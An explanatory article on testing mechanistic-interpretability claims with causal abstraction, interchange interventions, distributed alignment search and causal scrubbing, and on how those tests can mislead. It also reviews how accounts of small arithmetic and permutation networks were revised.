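Researchers can describe a circuit's computation incorrectly even when the circuit contains the right components and recurs across models. To test a description, they write it as an algorithm with explicit intermediate variables and match each variable to a signal in the network. They then change a variable and its matching signal in the same way and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. Most of these tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

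### The same change in the algorithm and the network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether the two results agree:

B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

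A slightly simplified version of their network has four neurons in its first layer:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The later layers compute y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|, and the network's answer is 1 if y = 0 and 0 otherwise.

If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, exactly one of the two neurons is 1. We can therefore match B₁ to h₁ and h₂ together, and B₂ to h₃ and h₄. The network gives the right answer for all 16 inputs, but so would a network that had memorised a table of answers, so we can't infer the intermediate steps from the answers alone.

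An interchange intervention tests those steps with two inputs, called the base and the source. In the algorithm, we run the base but set B₁ to its value on the source. In the network, we run the base but copy in h₁ and h₂ from the source. This is activation patching with a definite prediction about the new answer. Let the base be (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source (0, 1, 0, 0):

| Run | B₁ | B₂ | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
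|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with B₁ from the source | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each input gives 0 on its own, but the combination gives 1, so the network could not have passed this test by repeating either original output.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

translation(network after intervention i) = algorithm after the matching intervention

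for every intervention that the claim covers. In the stricter form called constructive abstraction, each variable also has its own set of neurons, and these sets do not overlap. An abstraction may leave out detail. For example, h₁ and h₂ register which of two unequal inputs is larger, and B₁ does not.

### Scoring the match

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the patched network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Over all 256 pairs, the IIA is 100% if we match B₁ to both h₁ and h₂, but 65.6% if we match it to h₁ alone. In the example above, h₁ is 0 in both runs, so copying h₁ alone changes nothing and the network outputs 0 instead of 1.

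An IIA of 65.6% is only 15.6 percentage points above what patching a neuron with no effect would score. That patch would score 50% here, because B₁ has the same value on the base and the source in half of the pairs.

A single score also doesn't show where the failures occur. An IIA of 81% could mean the algorithm fits 90% of the inputs and fails whenever a swap involves one of the others (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). It could also mean the algorithm fails occasionally on every kind of input. To tell these cases apart, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tries the swap in both directions between all sampled inputs, then looks for groups of inputs within which at least 98% of the swaps work.

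### Learning which directions to patch

Someone has to propose which of the network's signals match the algorithm's variables, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that testing the wrong matches can miss real structure. A variable may also lie along a direction that involves many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns such directions from data.

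If a variable lies along one direction u of length 1, the patch is

h_new = h_base + u (u·h_source − u·h_base)

This patch replaces the component of the base vector along u with the source's component and leaves the rest unchanged. Let u = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (2, 1) and h_source = (5, 0). The component along u is 2 for the base and 3 for the source, so the patch adds (3 − 2)u = (0.6, 0.8) to h_base, giving (2.6, 1.8). For a variable that needs k directions, DAS rotates both vectors into new coordinates, replaces k of the base's coordinates with the source's, and rotates the result back.

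Researchers keep the network's weights fixed and train the rotation by gradient descent so that the patched network gives the answers the algorithm predicts. They then measure IIA on new pairs. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. That is a strong conclusion, because DAS selects directions that produce the effect IIA measures. Testing on new pairs guards against overfitting, but it can't rule out a direction that produces the effect by a route the network doesn't normally use.

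Still, the search often fails, so a success carries some information. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry digit in four-digit addition, using a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to swap. It trained on 1,024 pairs of problems and tested on 64 new pairs, using two versions of a model from different stages of training. The patch produced the predicted answer for one of the 64 test pairs in one version (1.6%) and eight in the other (12.5%). The models could still have a carry variable, but store it in a place that the search didn't cover or in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

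### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, we usually change a variable and predict a new answer. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) instead treats a hypothesis as a list of signals that we can exchange without affecting what the network does. To test the hypothesis, we exchange all of them and predict that the network's behaviour will stay the same.

Suppose that, in the equality network, h₁ and h₂ affect the answer only by encoding whether the first two inputs are equal, and h₃ and h₄ only by encoding whether the last two are. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), we can then replace the values of h₁ and h₂ with those from any input whose first two values are equal, and the values of h₃ and h₄ with those from any other input whose last two values differ. If the hypothesis is right, the answer stays 0. In a deeper network, we work backwards from the output and make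 every replacement the hypothesis allows at each step.

A common score is the share of performance that survives. It has the same form as faithfulness, with the average loss L in place of the behaviour metric:

recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_random is the loss when the output comes from an unrelated input. Redwood Research applied the method to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

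Several kinds of false hypothesis can pass, including those that claim too much detail matters. Suppose someone claims that the answer depends on the exact values of x₁ and x₂, not just on whether they are equal. The researcher can then exchange h₁ and h₂ only between inputs with the same x₁ and x₂, which changes nothing, so the score is 100%. A hypothesis that every detail of every input matters would also score 100%, because it would permit no exchanges.

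Errors on different prompts can also cancel in the average, as they can in a faithfulness score. Scrubbing can't distinguish two variables that always have the same value in the dataset, such as "the name that occurs once" and "the first name" when every sentence names the recipient first.

### Why any algorithm can fit

An alignment map translates a network's signals into the coordinates we swap. A rotation can only do this with weighted sums of the signals, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be that simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function.

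An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how much work a map can do. Let one layer of a network store d₁, which equals B₁, and d₂, which is already the final answer. The output copies d₂ and ignores d₁. Now translate the layer into

b₁ = d₁

b₂ = 1 if d₁ = d₂, otherwise 0

The value b₂ always equals B₂. The map is invertible, because d₂ is 1 exactly when b₁ = b₂. If we take b₁ from a source, keep b₂ from the base and apply the inverse map, the new d₂ is the answer that the algorithm predicts. The output copies d₂, so IIA is 100%. But the later part of the network never compares B₁ with B₂; the inverse map does that when it translates the swapped values back.

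Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists for any algorithm that solves the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs never produce the same hidden state in any layer.
- From every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
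- The network solves the task.

They consider these conditions reasonable. For example, they prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly gives different inputs different hidden states, if we ignore rounding. The condition about possible answers can fail in theory, but earlier work suggests that language models can produce nearly all their tokens in practice.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

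1. Normal inputs produce only countably many hidden states, and there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give every state a different number on every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole state, so we can look up the value of any variable from it.
2. Swapping coordinates between different inputs produces combinations that no normal input produces. Each combination still contains enough information to work out what the algorithm would answer.
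3. The inverse map sends each combination to a hidden state from which the rest of the network gives that answer. There are uncountably many suitable states, so each combination can have its own and the map remains invertible.

In effect, the map contains a table of the algorithm's answers to every possible swap. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. It does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

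### High scores on untrained networks

To see what happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as alignment maps. They began with a version of the equality task in which each input is a vector of four numbers. IIA for the equality variables dropped substantially in the third layer of a trained network when they used rotations, but it was nearly perfect in every layer when they used the more flexible maps. A researcher who used only rotations might have concluded that the third layer no longer held those variables in a usable form.

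They then tried the same algorithm on a network with random weights. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. For the IOI task, they used an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. This algorithm had an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Heap and colleagues had already found features with readable labels in random networks, and these results show that random networks can also pass a test based on interventions.

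The theorem does not cover these networks, because they do not solve the task. They can still pass because IIA measures accuracy only on patched runs. An invertible map cannot correct a network's answer when the patched activations come from the same input, but it can move the answer towards the right one when they come from a different input. An IIA well above the network's ordinary accuracy therefore suggests that the map may have learned the task itself.

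IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm whose only step before computing the answer is to copy the first vector. Further experiments suggested that the trained maps were too small for this algorithm. On IOI, a map that reached 100% IIA on the usual test, which used new sentences with names from training, had low IIA when the sentences used names that had not occurred in training.

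### Restricting the maps

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. A linear map can't do what the translation in the d₁ and d₂ example does, because no linear function computes whether two bits are equal. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not apply to linear maps. As Pythia-410M trained, IIA with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while IIA with an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout. They find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring the linear map on that basis.

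A search restricted to linear maps may fail even when the algorithm is right, because the network may store a variable nonlinearly. But a search that allows nonlinear maps may succeed even when the algorithm is wrong. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and cite evidence that some networks encode syntax or sequences in ways that linear methods miss. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants added nonlinear functions to DAS, and the organisers warned that such maps are highly expressive.

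Philosophers faced a similar problem long before researchers began patching language models. Early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping links the states of one to the states of the other. Many philosophers came to see this as too permissive because of "triviality arguments", as Geiger, Harding and Icard recount. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose judging such questions by how well an account generalises and predicts. This approach fits the result with unfamiliar names and avoids assuming in advance that every variable is linear.

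*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes three further safeguards: giving each variable a separate set of low-level parts, penalising maps that leave out real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem of contrived maps but do not eliminate it. None of the three gives a general rule for how complex a map may be.

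### The dispute over subspace patching

Even a rotation can find a direction that the network does not use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. A network with three neurons is enough to produce one:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = h₃ + 2h₂

The output doesn't read h₁, and h₂ is 0 for every input, so the intact network gets its answer from h₃ alone. Now patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves h₃ untouched, from a source with x′ = 5 into a base with x = 1:

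| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x′ = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In general, the patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to both h₁ and h₂, so y = x + 2(x′ − x)/2 = x′. The IIA is 100%, the same as if we patched h₃. In Makelov and colleagues' terms, h₁ is disconnected because it tracks the input but can't affect the output, and h₂ is dormant because it could affect the output but normally stays constant. The patch gets the difference between the inputs from h₁ and changes the output through h₂.

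Ablation may not expose the illusion. Removing the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the neurons to (x/2, −x/2, x), which gives y = 0, so the direction would appear necessary as well as sufficient. We have to set both h₁ and h₂ to zero to see that y is still x without them.

Makelov and colleagues argue that suitable dormant directions are likely to exist in a high-dimensional space. Patching more directions at once doesn't avoid the problem, because the added directions may barely vary with the feature and so leave the illusion intact.

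Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024; Geiger is an author of both papers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main objection: a faithful representation can partly lie in directions that have no effect on later layers, so using those directions does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful. In the three-neuron network, for example, patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2 changes the neurons from (x, 0, x) to (x′, 0, x′), exactly the state that the source produces. Half of this change is in h₁, which has no effect on the output, but the patch works through h₃, as the network normally does. Wu and colleagues also argued that the reported illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating patches, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality.

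The two sides agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. Both can accept that the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output. Makelov and colleagues' definition requires both a disconnected part and a dormant part, so not every patch along a learned direction counts as an illusion. The reply does not dispute that patches with both parts occur, only that they are always unfaithful.

The remaining question is whether an explanation must describe how the network computes its output on normal inputs or only how it responds to interventions. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 works well for controlling y, but it is wrong as an account of how the network computes y from x, because h₂ varies only when an experimenter changes it.

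It helps to check whether a patch creates signals that never occur in normal operation, such as h₂ = 2. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls these divergent representations. It distinguishes harmless ones, which differ only in directions that later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways.

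### Joining two directions that the model does use

A patch can mislead even when neither direction is dormant. Sutter, Yao and colleagues combine a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated one that steers the output, and call the result a parasite feature. In their deliberately absurd example, the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the next verb is singular or plural, so "the man next to the counter" should lead to "is" and "the woman next to the counter" to "are".

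A patch that uses an invertible linear map can make a subject's gender change the verb even if the model doesn't connect the two, because the map can read one direction and write along another. Suppose a model's state is (g, n). The model uses g, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, to choose pronouns. It uses n to choose verbs, and the verb is plural when n is above 0. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so their states are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). If the patch reads the difference in g, which is 2, and adds 2 × (1, 1) to the state for the man, the result is (1, 1) and the verb becomes "are".

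A rotation has less freedom because it must read and write along the same direction. In this example it can raise n by at most 1, to the boundary between singular and plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that invertible linear maps can find parasite features if the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to their spread. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

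Their experiments used maps only slightly freer than rotations, each consisting of a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such a map made the subject's gender control the verb. That explanation is implausible, so they also tested a plausible one, the carry in two-digit addition. For instance, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but earlier attempts to find its carry variable with rotations had failed. The slightly freer map succeeded.

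Two further tests suggest that the model does not use a carry variable here, even though a high IIA would normally count as discovering one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues mapped the model's answers by moving its state to many points in the plane defined by the two coordinates. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. When they made the same kind of map for subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, as they should if the model uses the subject's number.

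Removing the whole plane lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. The learned plane therefore seems to matter slightly more than a random one, but far less than a carry variable should. Other components could have compensated for the loss, so the result is strong evidence against this carry variable but not proof. The model might also represent the carry nonlinearly, so the result doesn't rule out every carry variable.

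### What a passed test supports

Passing an interchange test shows only that the network responded as the algorithm predicts to the swaps the researchers tried. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that interventions support claims about how an edit affects a metric over a set of prompts, but that claims about what an untried intervention would have done on the same prompt remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

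The result does not single out one algorithm or one location. All 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found in a small XOR network passed perfectly. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction carries over to any invertible redescription of the same network, so we cannot determine from matching answers alone which coordinates the network "really" uses.

The evidence is stronger if the map is too simple to compute the algorithm itself, works on new names or numbers, and fails on an untrained network. It also helps if the patched signals stay within their normal range and removing the whole subspace damages the behaviour. A flexible map that works only on familiar inputs provides little evidence, even if its IIA is close to 100%.

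The conclusion also holds only at the algorithm's level of detail. In the equality network, the swaps support the claim that h₁ and h₂ together affect the answer as B₁ does, but they don't show how the network compares x₁ with x₂. A network that squared the difference between x₁ and x₂ could pass the same test. To distinguish the two networks, we would need an algorithm that includes the steps of the comparison.

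## Accounts of circuits that were later revised

Small networks trained on arithmetic are good for testing whether a network uses a proposed algorithm, because researchers can run every possible input and already understand the mathematics. Researchers have still revised their accounts of these networks several times. In one case, two groups studied the same task and architecture but described different algorithms.

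### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and only after about 10,000 passes through them did it get nearly all the others right. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network works as follows:

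1. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. Its attention and MLP layers combine the two points into cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), using identities such as cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.
3. It gives each possible answer c a logit that is a weighted sum of cos w(a+b−c) over several frequencies.

The cosine is largest when c is the right answer, but with k = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and a neighbouring answer 0.998. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

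This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula's values, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then described a second algorithm for the same task. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, both trained to add modulo 59. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary one used the algorithm above, which they called the Clock, and that the other averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. They called the averaging algorithm the Pizza, because it works inside the circle. For one frequency, the logits are:

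Clock: cos w(a+b−c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The extra factor appears because the midpoint of two points on a circle is closer to the centre when the points are further apart. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10, so a Pizza network needs other frequencies to tell such pairs apart. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91.4% with three.

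For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. A formula can evidently explain three quarters of the variance and still omit part of the mechanism. Zhong and colleagues also measured how independent the correct answer's logit is of a−b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

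These results showed that the account Nanda and colleagues gave was too narrow as a general description of how transformers learn modular addition, but did not contradict their claims about their own network.

### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose we want a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each condition selects a set of equally spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two sets share only 10.

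A prime such as 113 can't be divided into cosets like this. But a neuron with a given frequency still responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Neurons with different frequencies select different approximate cosets, and the right answer is where these overlap. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that run the same search with different data structures.

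This description makes a testable prediction, although one so general could be hard to refute. McCracken and colleagues prove that if frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed for the right answer to lead by a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their bound, multiplying the modulus by ten requires about three more frequencies if the right answer has to lead by a quarter of its score. Logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of frequencies in the networks they trained, including supposed Clocks and Pizzas.

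In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, many of the same researchers go further and argue that the Clock does not occur in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined the signals entering the MLP neurons in trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, more than 99% of the variance for neurons of one frequency lay in two dimensions, and the signals formed the disc of midpoints expected of a Pizza rather than the circle expected of a Clock.

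Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the Clock's circle cannot arise under certain conditions. The main ones are that each neuron's input is the sum of one wave in a and one in b, and that the phases of the two waves follow the same distribution. They report that trained networks overwhelmingly meet these conditions.

If this is right, Zhong and colleagues misidentified the algorithm in the ordinary transformer, but the original account is less affected. Nanda and colleagues found cos w(a+b) in the output of the MLP layer, and the disc is in the layer's input, so their formula for the logits can be correct even if the network combines a and b later than the Clock does. The shared disc does not explain the difference between 0.17 and 0.85, because two networks can have the same geometry at one stage and process it differently afterwards.

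Researchers have also mistaken a familiar algorithm for a new one. A network trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the network with waves suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents when numbers are written as powers of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, so 2 × 4 = 3⁶ = 1. The paper reanalysed the network in terms of these exponents and found that it used only a few frequencies and reduced multiplication to addition.

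### Permutations as matrices or cosets

Five items can be arranged in 120 ways, and any two rearrangements, or permutations, combine into another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the result. They proposed an algorithm based on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. The network supposedly looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate answer c the score

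tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ undoes c. Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

In the main network, the important matrices belonged to two irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones. One records whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps. The other, called the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices whose trace is the number of items left in place, minus 1. The score is 4 if c is right, because abc⁻¹ then leaves all five items in place, and 2 if c has two items swapped by mistake.

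The scores from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices for ab almost exactly from the hidden layer. Removing the standard representation of ab from that layer raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, while removing the parts that represented only a or b had no effect.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reproduced the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron distinguished only between cosets, which here are sets such as "all permutations that move item 1 to place 5". Suppose the first permutation moves item 1 to place k, and the second moves whatever is in place m to place 5. Together they move item 1 to place 5 exactly when k = m. A neuron can check this by assigning a number v to each place, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4,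 and computing

max(0, v(k) − v(m))

The result is 0 when k = m. It is also 0 when the difference is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Many such neurons together rule out every wrong answer.

The two accounts predict almost the same logits. The number of these cosets that ab and c share is the number of items they move to the same place, which is the trace in the standard representation plus 1. The 84.8% therefore does not show which account is right. Stander and colleagues made this argument more generally and reported finding no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the even-or-odd representation, where the "matrices" are single numbers. The recovery of ρ(ab) from the hidden layer does not show which account is right either, because any network that solves the task needs enough information there to identify ab.

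They also tested predictions specific to cosets. If pairs of neurons together approximate |v(k) − v(m)|, then replacing max(0, x) with |x| throughout the network should not hurt performance. Accuracy across 128 networks stayed at 100% and the loss fell, an improvement that the matrix account gave no reason to expect. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as they had predicted.

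### Combining the two accounts

These interventions were weaker evidence than they seemed. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. They proposed a third account that keeps the main observations of both groups.

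The standard representation acts on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced vectors, one for each item. The matrix of any permutation simply rearranges these vectors. Each neuron uses two of them, b and b′, and projects the rearranged vectors onto a direction a that all the neurons in the circuit share. The five projections are the numbers v in the coset account, which had not explained how the network coordinates them across neurons. If x and y are the two permutations and z is a candidate answer, the circuit's score for z is

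f(z) = −Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] · max(0, a·b − a·b′)

with the sum over all 25 pairs of vectors. For the right answer, the matrix ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) leaves every vector unchanged. The product b · b′ is then largest when b = b′, but those terms vanish because a·b − a·b′ is 0. With the projections 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the right answer scores 8. An answer that wrongly swaps the items with projections 4 and 2 scores 6, and one that swaps those with 4 and −4 scores 0.

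This account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one that also has 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest set of vectors that the other representation rearranges has ten members, compared with five for the standard one, so a complete circuit needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues prove that if a neuron's weights are both built from one irreducible representation and constant on cosets, the weights must have the form in the new account. Each of the earlier groups had therefore found a real property of the neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account also included a multiplication step that its evidence did not establish. McCracken and colleagues, however, say that the coset results refuted the claim that networks generally use the matrix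 algorithm.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports part of Wu and colleagues' account, including the role of representations. It proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. Training also reduces the neuron's matrix of coefficients to rank one (the product of a column and a row), the form that Wu and colleagues had found. The proof covers two-layer networks that square their inputs and train on every pair, and it relies on an idealised version of training. It does not establish that the vectors belong to a small set that the permutations rearrange.

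### Turning an explanation into a proof

Since interventions had not settled the dispute, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to prove that the whole network's accuracy is at least a certain value. The circuit verification methods described earlier instead prove that a circuit stays close to the model.

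A computer can prove the accuracy of a permutation network without any explanation by running all 14,400 pairs of inputs. A good explanation should make the proof cheaper without lowering the proven accuracy much. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly presents compact proofs as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. Wu and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
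2. Calculate by how much the idealised network favours the right answer over any other.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can change that lead.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the lead exceeds this limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

For example, if the right answer leads by 2 in the idealised network and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 1.5, the real network is certainly right. If the limit is 2.5, the proof fails, even though the network may still be right. The second step takes little compute under Wu and colleagues' account. The score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the lead is the same for every pair of inputs and running the idealised network once is enough.

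They trained 100 networks on permutations of five items and compared three proofs:

| Proof | Mean proven accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Coset account | 0% | – |

The 50.4% is an average over two groups. About half of the networks had a bound near 100%, and the others had a bound of 0%. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of them didn't fit the account. In some, the direction *a* varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. The mean bound for the 55 networks without either problem was 91.7%, but this figure is higher because they looked for exceptions among the failures. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

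The 0% bound for the coset account is weaker evidence than the high bounds, because a poor bound may only mean that nobody has found a good proof. Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn the account into a proof, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. A tight bound that takes little compute to verify is strong evidence that an explanation captures something real about the network, but it does not show that no other explanation would work.

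The method will be difficult to extend to language models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* applied it to one-layer transformers without MLP blocks, trained to find the largest of several numbers, and identified "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle. These are small, patternless differences between the real network and the explanation. If there were 100 of them, each of size 0.01 and with a random sign, they would typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1. Further layers can then amplify the total. The paper suggests replacing worst-case proofs with guarantees about typical cases, which would be easier to obtain but weaker.

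### Heads that work against the right name

GPT-2 small's negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, were first described as working against the right name in IOI sentences. That description was accurate for those sentences but too narrow. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), when earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already occurred in the text, these heads lower that word's score. In the apple sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which occurred earlier, so the negative name movers lower its score. Wang and colleagues' guess that the heads hedge against confident mistakes may still be right, since lowering the score of a word the model already favours makes its prediction less confident.

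Evidence from another model, GPT-2 Medium, links copy suppression to the IOI task. The researchers tested all 384 of the model's heads for copy suppression, and the two that stood out most were among the three that most reduced the model's preference for the correct name on IOI. This overlap would be very unlikely by chance. The researchers also found weaker cases in Pythia models.

Copy suppression also explains why ablating one of these heads can understate its effect. If ablation stops head 10.7 from suppressing "Mary", the prediction of "Mary" is still strong at head 11.10, which then suppresses it more than usual. *Copy Suppression* reports that head 11.10 accounts for up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect (its effect through later components).

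Every right answer in the IOI dataset is a name that has already appeared, so researchers need other kinds of text to tell whether the heads suppress names in particular or repeated words in general. Resolving the dispute over permutations instead required evidence about how the neurons' weights fit together, because the researchers already had all 14,400 pairs and the logits fitted both accounts.
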